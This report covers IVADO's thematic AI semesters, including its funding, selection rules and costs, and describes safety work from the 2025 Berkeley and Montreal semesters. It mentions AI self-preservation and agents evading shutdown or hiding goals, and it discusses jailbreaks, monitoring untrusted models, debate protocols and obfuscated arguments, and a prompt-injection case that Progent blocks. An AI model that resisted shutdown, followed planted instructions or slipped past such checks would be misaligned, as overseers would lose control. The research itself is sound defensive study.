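# IVADO's thematic semesters on artificial intelligence

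## How the programme began and how a semester works (2023 to 2024)

IVADO is a Montreal consortium for research, training and knowledge transfer in artificial intelligence (AI). Five Quebec universities belong to it: Université de Montréal, which leads, Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill University. Since January 2025, IVADO has run a series of thematic semesters. Each brings researchers together for several months to work on one question in AI, with an introductory school, a few workshops and research visits of a month or more. The overview in IVADO's *Thematic Programs* lists four themes up to mid-2026: large language models, autonomous agents, reasoning, and the statistical foundations of AI. A fifth semester, also in 2026, covered AI governance.

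Three terms recur in the series. A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. An agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking its own actions, such as browsing the web, running code or calling other software. When announcing its semester on agents, IVADO (2025) emphasised those that work "without constant human supervision". Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value.

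### The grant and the R3AI programme

A federal grant of $93 million paid for IVADO's creation in 2016 (all dollar amounts in this report are Canadian). Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund announces major new investment in artificial intelligence* (2023) gives its full name as the Institute for Data Valorization. Three of its five current universities founded it, with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as scientific director.

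A second, larger grant funds the semesters. On 28 April 2023 the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal programme that backs large university initiatives, awarded $124.5 million to Université de Montréal and its four partners, with IVADO in charge of spending it over seven years. The award was one of 11 totalling $1.4 billion, and the fund chooses winners by international peer review in a competition held every seven years (Government of Canada, 2023). IVADO (2023) expected partner contributions to raise the $124.5 million to $500 million, and planned to hire 48 professors.

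The grant pays for a research programme called R3AI, for "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI. IVADO's *Towards a better digital future* (2023) reports that Bengio explained the three words at the launch event in June 2023 by describing three failings of AI at the time. Models lacked robustness because they too often failed on data unlike what they had seen before. They behaved like black boxes, which Bengio counted as a lack of reasoning. They also carried and amplified human biases, which made them hard to call responsible. Aaron Courville, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal, succeeded Bengio as scientific director in April 2025 (IVADO, 2025), and the programme kept the same three words.

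R3AI covers a wide range of subjects. In the funder's summary, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Université de Montréal* entry, "misalignment" means a poor fit between the way organisations adopt AI and the ethical, social and legal rules that ought to govern its use. Alignment in the AI safety sense came in through one of R3AI's research clusters, the standing teams that carry out most of the programme. IVADO (2023) counted nine clusters when the grant arrived. It now counts ten, and the tenth, with Bengio among its leaders, works on AI safety and alignment. Its subjects include present harms from systems that do not do what people intend, a possible loss of control over very powerful AI, and the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists or hostile states. A semester on the dangers of autonomous agents therefore fits R3AI as easily as one on statistics. Reviewers look first at a proposed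 theme's fit with R3AI, and few serious topics in AI would fail that test.

### What IVADO announced in October 2024

IVADO launched the thematic semesters on 15 October 2024, a year and a half after the grant (IVADO, 2024). It promised four a year, each lasting four to six months and including about four large in-person events, mostly in Montreal. A scientific committee of Canadian and foreign experts would run each semester. The first opened less than three months later in Berkeley, California, in partnership with the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. IVADO held two of the promised four semesters in 2025.

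Luc Vinet, IVADO's chief executive, argued that the semesters would produce "discoveries and innovations that might not have happened without this framework" by putting people from different disciplines in one place and making them interact. Vinet is a mathematical physicist who had twice directed the Centre de recherches mathématiques, Université de Montréal's mathematics research centre. Foutse Khomh, a scientific co-director of IVADO, stressed flexibility, since a semester could take up a new problem in AI and stay with it long enough to go deep. IVADO also wanted organisers, speakers and participants from many countries.

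Vinet's claim is about what would not otherwise have happened, so attendance figures cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require tracing papers and collaborations back to a meeting during a semester. Khomh's claim is easier to check against the programme's rules, because a programme meant to respond to new problems has to choose its themes fairly late.

### How IVADO chooses a theme

The rules appear most fully in IVADO's *Call for Proposals* for semesters in 2028. Anyone interested may submit a proposal, and IVADO advises would-be organisers to talk to its team first. It will support up to four semesters that year, two in each half. (The call puts the break between the halves at the end of June in one passage and at the end of July in another, and organisers may ask for other dates anyway.)

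Proposals were due on 9 February 2026. IVADO's scientific committee was to evaluate them in March and send its recommendations to the international advisory committee, which was to meet in May to discuss them. IVADO's *Governance* lists industrial members and a student representative on the scientific committee, alongside professors. The international advisory committee is a newer group that advises IVADO on strategy.

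Reviewers work from four groups of criteria:

- The science: how well the theme fits R3AI, and whether the research community around it is large and active enough to fill a semester.
- The relevance of the topic: its significance within AI, its timeliness, and what it would add to similar programmes elsewhere.
- The participants: whether leading researchers have confirmed their interest. Organisers should sound them out informally before they submit anything.
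- The organising committee: its diversity and mix of disciplines, and the importance of the semester to IVADO's own academic community.

Timeliness is a difficult criterion to apply, because reviewers have to guess which questions in a fast-moving field will still be open when the semester begins. A semester that starts in January 2028 begins 23 months after the deadline for proposals, and one that starts in July 2028 almost 29 months after it. The requirements for a large, active community and for confirmed leaders also favour established subjects. There are good practical reasons to plan this early, since well-known professors fill their calendars well ahead and visas take time. But it is hard to reconcile with the flexibility that Khomh promised at the launch, unless organisers keep the theme broad and settle the content of the workshops late.

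Between April and December 2025, IVADO also rewrote the form organisers use to set out a semester. The April and December versions differ on most substantive points.

| | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | One bootcamp and three week-long workshops | One bootcamp and two or three workshops of no set length |
| Length of the semester | Four to six months | Not fixed |
| Case for the theme | Three to five pages, plus expected outcomes and fit with R3AI | Summary of up to 500 words with the main scientific objective |
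| Organisers | One or two chairs and four or five others, with biographies | Chairs and committee, with one named coordinator |
| Guest speakers | No limit given | At most 24, about six a day |
| Money | No budget requested | At most $55,000 per activity |

IVADO loosened its requirements for the format and the written justification. It had said in April that it would consider other formats, so the change partly turned an exception into the norm. The semester on agents, announced that same month, already had only two workshops, of three and four days. The December form is stricter about speakers and money. It also has questions about daily schedules and the kinds of people to invite, which make it read more like a planning document than a bid, and organisers may well fill it in once the theme is settled. The call for 2028 keeps the older pattern of three week-long workshops over four to six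 months.

### What happens during a semester

The organisers are responsible for the scientific side of the semester. IVADO expects them to spend most of it in Montreal and to attend every workshop in full and in person, which is demanding for professors who teach elsewhere. IVADO's staff handle the venue, communications, logistics and help for participants. Under the December form, the coordinator also meets regularly with IVADO's team and coordinates the rest of the committee.

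A semester opens with the bootcamp, an intensive introductory school. Participants may include computer scientists, neuroscientists and lawyers, who need some shared grounding before they can debate usefully.

The workshops follow, each on a different aspect of the theme. A standard workshop runs from Monday to Friday, with four or five one-hour talks a day and the rest of the time free for informal discussion. IVADO budgets for up to 70 people in the room. It pays for the speakers' travel and accommodation, while other participants pay their own way. IVADO records and streams every talk but discourages people from taking part by Zoom, in keeping with Vinet's view that the value lies in meeting in person.

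Long-term visitors provide continuity between these events. They are senior and junior researchers who live in Montreal for at least a month, and often for two or more. They attend the workshops and seminars, mentor students and work with local colleagues. IVADO pays each visitor a stipend of $4,200 a month towards housing and travel. The call gives the number of visitors as 10 to 14 in one passage and 12 to 14 in another.

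In a semester that follows these rules exactly, stipends for 12 to 14 visitors would cost between $50,400 and $58,800 if everyone stayed for the minimum of one month, and between $201,600 and $235,200 if everyone stayed for four. With four or five one-hour talks a day, a five-day workshop has 20 to 25 talks, so three workshops have 60 to 75 hours of talks. The December limit of 24 speakers, if it applies to each workshop, gives nearly the same number over four days. At 70 people each, the three workshops have 210 places, though fewer than 210 people would attend if some came more than once.

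Besides the stipends, a semester's costs include the venue, the speakers' travel and hotels, and the salaries of the staff who organise everything. The December form's ceiling of $55,000 for each of four activities suggests that some of these costs come to at most $220,000, presumably including the speakers' travel. With one month of stipends, a semester comes to about $270,000 to $280,000 before salaries. Four semesters a year would cost about $1.1 million, or around 6 per cent of a grant that averages just under $18 million a year. A single research cluster can receive up to $1.95 million over three years under the rules that IVADO (2026) set for March 2027 to February 2030. If actual spending is close to the published ceilings, the semesters are a small item in R3AI's budget.

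### Two schemes that resemble the semesters

On the same day as the semesters, IVADO announced a Visiting Scholar Program offering stays of two to six months to professors, postdoctoral researchers and other leading researchers. It now accepts only active professors, for stays of one to four months that must be under 120 days. The limit probably comes from a Canadian exemption that lets visiting researchers work for up to 120 days without a work permit. Scholars receive $4,200 a month, the same as a semester's long-term visitors, plus a return economy flight.

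Visiting scholars and semester visitors come for different purposes. A visiting scholar can apply at any time of year, with a letter of support from someone at IVADO, and may join a research cluster and have little to do with any semester. In practice, IVADO does not separate the two groups. IVADO's *Long Term Visitors* lists its guests under the heading "Visiting Scholar Program", including a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Regensburg whom the current rules for scholars would exclude.

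The other scheme is a Franco-Quebec exchange semester in AI, which IVADO (2025) and Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science and technology, opened in April 2025. It paid for individual visits of two to five weeks, in either direction, between mid-June and mid-November. Unlike the thematic semesters, it had no common theme, bootcamp or series of workshops, only a launch event in Paris and a closing conference in Montreal. According to IVADO, the first call had room for 10 to 15 visitors from France, at €2,500 to €4,500 each, and up to 10 from Quebec, at $4,000 to $7,000. Applicants could work on anything from health or materials science to supply chains.

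The partners repeated the exchange in 2026, and IVADO offered up to 25 stays. By September they had chosen six projects. IVADO's *Six projets retenus pour les semestres 2026 d'échanges franco-québécois en IA* (2026) describes projects including an automated analysis of the arguments in Justin Trudeau's rhetoric, a method for reading ultrasound images during brain tumour surgery, and work on generative AI that uses very little energy.

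## Spring 2025: language models and their safety, in Berkeley

IVADO held its first thematic semester in California because it joined an existing programme there. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a research centre at UC Berkeley, was devoting the 2024–2025 academic year to large language models and transformers, the type of neural network behind most of them. IVADO (2024) announced on 17 October, two days after launching the thematic semesters, that it would become a partner for the second half of the year. The partnership let IVADO avoid the long preparation that a semester of its own would have needed.

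The two institutes jointly organised and paid for the semester, according to *AI Meets Neuroscience* (2025) by Danilo Bzdok, a McGill professor and one of IVADO's scientific co-directors. IVADO funded its share with support from the federal grant that funds R3AI, and spent part of that share on bringing Canadians to Berkeley. IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* describes travel grants of $3,000 per workshop for researchers at Canadian universities, with priority for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and other early-career researchers. IVADO also planned places for 8 to 10 long-term visitors from Canada.

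The programme ran from January to May 2025, with three week-long workshops and no bootcamp. IVADO (2024) named the eight members of its scientific committee in November. Only Yoshua Bengio and Siva Reddy, a McGill specialist in language models, were based in Montreal. The others were Yejin Choi of Nvidia, Boaz Barak of Harvard, Sasha Rush of Cornell, Surbhi Goel of the University of Pennsylvania, and Shafi Goldwasser and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley.

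### Two workshops on how language models work

The workshop of 3 to 7 February compared language models with the human mind. IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience* lists 21 talks by linguists, neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists. Children learn a language from far less data than a model needs, and Bzdok reports that this gap remained unexplained. Speakers also disagreed about whether models capture something real about human language or only the statistics of word sequences. This disagreement reopened old arguments about Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which the models seem to support in some respects and undermine in others. Rush spoke about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that had released its R1 model in January.

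Rush and Swabha Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California organised the workshop of 31 March to 4 April, on what would come after the standard approach of training ever larger transformers on a fixed body of text. Several of the 21 talks in IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* concern inference-time computation, which means letting a model work longer on a question instead of making the model bigger. Others concern different designs, such as the diffusion models for text that Kilian Weinberger of Cornell spoke about. These refine a whole passage in steps, whereas an ordinary language model adds one word after another. Reddy was the only listed speaker from IVADO's universities, compared with none in February.

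### Safety-Guaranteed LLMs, 14 to 18 April

IVADO's researchers had a much larger part in the April workshop, giving six of the 23 talks listed in IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*. Bengio and Reddy organised the workshop with Rush and Vazirani. Its aim was to find theoretical grounds for believing that a superintelligent model would stay safe, and IVADO described its flavour as "futuristic". Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as well as from universities. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports a Canadian delegation of 32 professors and students. If each received the standard grant, their travel cost IVADO $96,000.

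Part of the week dealt with existing models. Some talks covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, and ways to train models to resist them. Others discussed how to monitor a model that its own developers do not trust. According to IVADO, a recurring theme was that models need safety checks while they are running, not only during training.

Members of the public interrupted one talk to demand a complete stop to AI development. IVADO did not identify the talk or the protesters, but treated the interruption as a sign of rising public anxiety and of the need for open discussion about governing AI. The protesters wanted more than Bengio did, but their positions were closer than the interruption suggests. The paper behind his lecture that week argues that people should not build superintelligent agents until they find a way to make them safe by design.

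### Scientist AI: a predictor with a veto

Bengio gave the lecture on 15 April. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out his proposal in full. The proposal starts from the two main ways of training AI. Imitating human text can pass on human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, has a related problem, because a system pursuing almost any goal does better if nobody can switch it off.

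Scientist AI would make predictions and have no goals. One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the data and weights each by its plausibility. The other part, the inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI differs from a language model mainly in how it treats text. When the data contain a statement, it takes as fact only that somebody wrote it, and treats the statement's truth as one possible reason they did. It therefore tries to explain a lie or a threat in the data and is not rewarded for imitating it.

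Such a predictor could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, the check has three steps:

1. The world model works out the plausible interpretations of the safety rule, since a rule against "harm" can mean several things.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above the limit people have set, the guardrail rejects the action.

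When the theories disagree, the guardrail can block an action that looks safe under the most likely one. In an invented example, two theories have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The action has a 0.001 chance of causing harm under the first theory and a 0.3 chance under the second. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.031. If the limit is 0.01, the guardrail blocks the action.

However, averaging does not always protect people. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, the committee may vote for a harmful action. Listening only to the most worried member would be safer, but then any far-fetched theory could block every action. They instead multiply each theory's weight by its chance of harm, pick the theory with the largest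 product, and use that theory's chance of harm. The table applies averaging and this rule to the same two theories, with the same limit of 0.01, as the pessimistic theory becomes less plausible.

| Weight of the pessimistic theory | Average chance of harm | Result of averaging | Chance of harm under the cautious rule | Result of the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | Blocks | 0.3 | Blocks |
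| 0.01 | 0.004 | Allows | 0.3 | Blocks |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | Allows | 0.001 | Allows |

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the cautious figure. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those under consideration, with a starting weight above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. An agent's experience in the world rarely meets the second condition. A separate result covers other kinds of data, but its bound holds only with some probability. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and in practice a neural network would have to approximate the weights.

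The main objection to Scientist AI is that a machine that only answers questions may still become an agent, because people act on its answers. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, a good strategy would be to give answers that make the world easier to predict. Publishing a forecast can also make it come true, as when an election forecast sways the vote. If any of several forecasts would prove accurate once published, the predictor in effect chooses the outcome.

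Bengio and colleagues reply by removing the incentive and the memory. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after an answer would affect that training. The predictor would start afresh with every question. Users could also ask about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer, so that a forecast could not fulfil itself. A hidden agenda would make a theory longer, and longer theories start with less weight. Ten extra bits of description divide the starting weight by 1,024.

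Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned this reply into a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Under this theorem, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

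Those figures are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The inequality is easy to show, but the case for safety depends on both R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a major harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a random predictor is very unlikely to produce. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are reasonable, but much weaker than a proof.

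A predictor that is safe in this sense can still be misused. Someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, taking that action, and feeding back the result. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and calls for security measures and regulation.

### Debate: two AI systems and a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Georgios Piliouras, listed for the workshop under the Singapore University of Technology and Design, spoke about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an answer. Two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a point small enough for a person to judge. The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

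Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped that assumption for the honest side. One model solves a task and writes out its full reasoning, a second model looks for a wrong step, and a person judges only the step in dispute. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the task, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is, so a person checking a legal contract would read a fixed number of sentences.

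The guarantee is that a correct answer wins with a probability above one half and a wrong answer with a probability below it, and repeating the debate widens the gap. This depends on large assumptions. There must be a written argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and the models must be able to produce it. The models must also be good at predicting human judgements, and training must lead them to the winning strategies. This may be realistic for a contract or a piece of software, but it is harder to imagine for a judgement that an expert makes by intuition.

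Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. The alternative is recursive debate, in which the debaters split a claim into smaller claims, choose one, split that again, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. This version faces the main objection to debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. The honest opponent may know that there is a mistake somewhere and still lose because they cannot point to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that this had already happened in experiments, without anyone designing it.

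Their reply, published two months after the workshop, changes who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing from hiding a mistake so well that even the prover cannot find it.

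Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover also wins, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 independent, necessary steps is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent lowers that of the conclusion to 37 per cent. A program with many overlapping tests does better, because the conclusion does not depend on any single test.

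So the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. That is the right priority for safety, but it makes the method less useful, and nobody knows how many important arguments are stable. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

### Cryptography and model internals

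Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, spoke about what the theory of cryptography can contribute to AI safety. Debate is closely related to the interactive proofs she helped develop, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and can still tell whether the answer is right. Her work on delegating computations to untrusted machines inspired the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used in 2023. The classical theorems do not carry over directly, because they apply to problems with exact mathematical definitions and fail when a step depends on something as opaque as human judgement. Having two provers compete is one way to avoid this problem.

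Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, spoke about probabilistic safety guarantees that use a model's internals, meaning the computations inside it rather than its answers.

### The two proposals by late 2026

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit working on Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In February 2026, the federal government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which began raising money to grow to more than 200 staff, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026). That month, Canada and Germany also named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in a joint declaration, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

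The science is at an earlier stage than the fundraising. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. Their theorem covers a single predictor behind its own guardrail. It does not cover honest mistakes, attacks through malicious prompts, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor, so it does not yet establish that a Scientist AI could keep a powerful agent in check. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Scientist AI as only one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

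Progress on debate has been mainly theoretical. The corrected proof for the prover-estimator version dates from July 2026, by which time Irving had moved to an organisation called Resolution. That same month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposed a protocol with a single prover and no second debater. Experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in these experiments that debate makes judgements more accurate, but using a language model as the judge is a poor test of whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

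### Recordings, recaps and papers

The semester's most tangible output is its recorded talks. The Simons Institute posts them on its SimonsTV channel about two weeks after they take place, according to IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and IVADO links to the April workshop's recordings. Bzdok wrote a recap of the February workshop, and IVADO wrote one of the April workshop.

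IVADO names no papers that came out of the semester, and the research described above is hard to credit to it. The original debate proposal dates from 2018, the version with a fixed number of human judgements from 2023, the paper on cautious theories from August 2024, and the Scientist AI paper from February 2025, two months before Bengio's lecture. The prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, is the most likely by date to have come out of the semester, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had been publishing together on debate since 2023.

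## Autumn 2025: autonomous agents and their risks, in Montreal

IVADO held its second thematic semester from August to December 2025 in Montreal, where it is based. IVADO's *Autonomous LLM Agents* sets two questions for the semester: how researchers can build agents that work in complex environments without constant human supervision, and how they can make sure that these agents are reliable and safe in the real world.

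Three of the seven organisers came from IVADO's universities: Siva Reddy, Yoshua Bengio and Christopher Pal, a deep learning researcher at Polytechnique Montréal. The others were Dawn Song and Alane Suhr of UC Berkeley, Yu Su of Ohio State University and Victor Zhong of the University of Waterloo. IVADO lists four long-term visitors, compared with the 10 to 14 in its call for 2028. Three of them, Joyce Chai of Michigan, Abhik Roychoudhury of the National University of Singapore and Ivan Titov of Edinburgh and Amsterdam, spoke at the October workshop. The fourth, Desmond Elliott of Copenhagen, is not on the programme of any event.

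Each event cost $40 for students, $70 for postdoctoral researchers and $120 for professors and other senior researchers. IVADO's industrial members paid $240, for the bootcamp only. The November workshop filled up, according to IVADO.

IVADO appears to have changed its plans for that workshop before announcing the semester on 1 April 2025. IVADO's undated French page, *Les agents LLM autonomes*, lists the capabilities of agents and the obstacles to research on them for October, and evaluating safety, reducing risks and building safe agents for November. In the announcement, safety is in October and deployment in November.

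### The August bootcamp

The bootcamp ran from 12 to 15 August at Université de Montréal. IVADO's programme devoted each day to one kind of agent, with a 90-minute survey of the field, one or two research talks and an afternoon tutorial. The first day covered agents that write software, and Microsoft researchers taught a tutorial on training agents to debug code. The second day covered agents that use a web browser, and Alexandre Lacoste of the software company ServiceNow taught participants to build and test one.

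The third day was about robots. The fourth covered agents that interact with one another or with people, and ended with a tutorial by Quentin Bertrand of Inria on how cooperation emerges among learning agents. Aaron Courville took up the same problem in November.

### October: what agents could do

The October workshop had 21 talks over four days at HEC Montréal. According to IVADO's *1st Workshop*, the aim was to bring together people who work on capability and people who work on safety. Five of the speakers came from Carnegie Mellon University and three from IVADO's own universities.

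Several talks covered practical issues in building agents. Tur (2025) reports in *Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop* that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon concluded from coding agents already in use that simple designs scale well, and that agents do best when they can both click through an interface and call software directly. Titov warned that the reasoning a model writes out may be a false account of how it reached its answer. This matters for safety because reading that reasoning is one of the easiest ways to supervise an agent.

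Su told the workshop that agents operating a computer had levelled off at about 60 per cent on OSWorld and WebArena, two standard tests of desktop and web tasks. OSWorld scores have since risen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the test, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent in August 2026 and the best agent at 90.2 per cent. Steel's *osworld 2*, which covers a harder successor, gives the leading models about 70 per cent when partly finished tasks earn credit, but the two models with a published figure for whole tasks complete only 31 to 32 per cent of them.

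### Mind2Web 2: marking long answers

Su also presented a way of marking such partly finished work. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), by researchers at Ohio State and Amazon, tests agents that search the web and write an answer with sources. Its 130 tasks took more than 1,000 hours of human work to prepare. Many have no fixed answer, because prices and hotel vacancies change, so a marker cannot compare the agent's answer with a key.

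Each task instead has a rubric tree, which splits the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller questions until each has a yes or no answer. The scores then move up the tree. If any critical part does not pass, the part above it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the average of the non-critical parts below it, or one if there are none.

Suppose someone asks for three hotels in Lyon on a given weekend, each under €150 and with a link. The dates are critical to the whole answer, so three good hotels on the wrong weekend score zero. Each hotel is a non-critical part, but its price and link are critical to that hotel, so an answer with one hotel over the limit scores two thirds. Only a score of one counts as success.

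The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. Each task has its own marking program, which uses a language model to extract claims from the answer and compare them with the cited pages. A human evaluator redid 720 of the programs' yes-or-no decisions and disagreed with 35. On review, 27 of the disagreements were the human's mistakes and one came from conflicting sources. The other seven were errors by the programs, about 1 per cent of the decisions.

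This is very accurate for a single decision, but the average task needs 34. If errors were independent, about 28 per cent of such tasks would contain at least one. Many errors would make little difference to the score, but one on a critical point could reduce it to zero. The programs also accept a claim if one cited page supports it, so they check whether an answer has support, not whether it is true.

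OpenAI Deep Research performed best of the ten systems tested in 2025. It fully completed 28 per cent of the tasks and took about eight minutes on each. People completed 54 per cent of a 30-task sample and took about 18 minutes on each. The participants' most common mistake was breaking one of the task's conditions. For example, one listed the University of Waterloo as an American institution.

### Guardrails outside the model

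An agent that reads email or web pages may come across text that someone planted to mislead it. Training a model to ignore such text helps, but does not guarantee that it will do so every time. Song and Bo Li, of the University of Illinois, presented defences that check the model's actions from outside without changing the model.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, including Song, apply an old rule of computer security: a program should have only the permissions it needs for the task. Progent keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make, down to details such as the recipient of a message, and blocks everything else. A language model drafts the list from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Their main example works like this:

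1. A user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The agent may search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs three more tools. Adding them widens the list, so someone has to approve the change.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the list now allows messages to that account only. This narrows the list, so it takes effect automatically.
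4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The language model that revises the list might also follow the planted instruction and try to add permission to send email. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares each new list with the old one. Any change that would let the agent do more needs approval, while changes that only reduce its permissions take effect automatically.

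Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second set, ASB. The agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6 per cent of the changes to the list on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough for a person to consider each one properly. Users can also set Progent to approve every change automatically, but that removes most of the protection.

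*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that makes the agent give its user false information. The review also warns that people make mistakes when they write rules, and that malicious text could lead the system to loosen its own restrictions. The approval step largely addresses the last risk. But an allowed action can still do harm. In the example, the rule fixes who receives the Slack message but not what it says, so a misled agent could still post a false summary.

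Li's *ShieldAgent* (2025) works from written safety policies instead of a list of permissions. It turns a policy into logical rules, then plans how to check whether the facts in each rule hold for the agent's next action. It saves checks that worked and reuses them in similar cases. The rules let it handle policies that cover more than which tools an agent may use, but its verdict depends on getting those facts right, whereas Progent only has to match a call against a list.

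Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, argued that blocking unsafe actions is not enough, because a robot that stops halfway through a movement may drop what it is carrying. Bajcsy's guardrails are therefore designed to predict danger and steer the system back to safety.

### Bengio's case against agents

Bengio, although one of the organisers, questioned the aim of building more autonomous agents. In his October talk, he presented Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that he had proposed in Berkeley, as a way to avoid losing control of AI. Tur describes the talk as a call to move from competition between agents to "epistemic cooperation", in which AI helps people understand the world and leaves action to them.

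Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of UC San Diego, who spoke next, was more optimistic, arguing that developers can make agents both capable and safe through their choice of starting model, rewards and training environment, along with a modest amount of detailed human feedback.

The two positions differ on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from outsiders who mislead an agent, or from careless mistakes, limited permissions and better training deal with much of it. Bengio is more concerned about an agent that has harmful goals of its own and is clever enough to pursue them through permitted actions. A list of permissions offers little protection against such an agent, since nobody can list every way that harmless steps could combine to cause harm. But people want agents because they get work done, and a predictor that never acts cannot replace them. Bengio's proposal to use the predictor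 as a guardrail assumes that some agents will exist.

### November: rules, users and present harms

The November workshop ran from the 17th to the 19th, with 13 talks and a panel. In *2nd Workshop*, IVADO promised lessons from early industry adopters and from connecting agents to existing software. Speakers came from Google, Google DeepMind and the AI company Cohere, but most talks were about values, evaluation and safety, which are closer to the theme on the French page than to deployment.

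Peter Henderson of Princeton spoke about the ambiguity of rules. *When AI Becomes Agentic* (Zambrano, 2026) reports that he began with a story in which robots obey rules against harming people until they discover the loopholes. Courts have long dealt with unclear wording, if imperfectly, by arguing over what a law means. Henderson asked whether similar methods could work for AI agents.

His point applies to some guardrails more than others. Progent's rules are precise because they cover narrow questions, such as whether a message is going to the named account. A policy against "harm" or "harassment" needs interpretation before a program can check it, and a system such as ShieldAgent can apply its rules perfectly even if those rules misstate the policy. Bengio's guardrail allows for several readings of a rule, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

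Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, who studies ethics and technology, called her talk "Human Extinction is Not the Worst that Could Happen". In Zambrano's account, she discussed privacy, accountability and disinformation, and asked how to build an information environment that people can trust. Her talk challenges the priorities of much AI safety research. Even without superintelligence, an agent can obey its user, stay within its permissions and still expose other people's private information or fill the web with falsehoods. Measures against these harms would not necessarily prevent a loss of control, so Nissenbaum's concerns add to Bengio's rather than replace them.

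Other speakers asked whose wishes an agent should follow. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere reported that language models are poor at imitating users who are not American or not native English speakers, which is a problem for developers who test agents on simulated users. The plans people say they prefer are also often not the most helpful to them. Max Bartolo of Google DeepMind warned that people may choose a wrong answer because they like its format.

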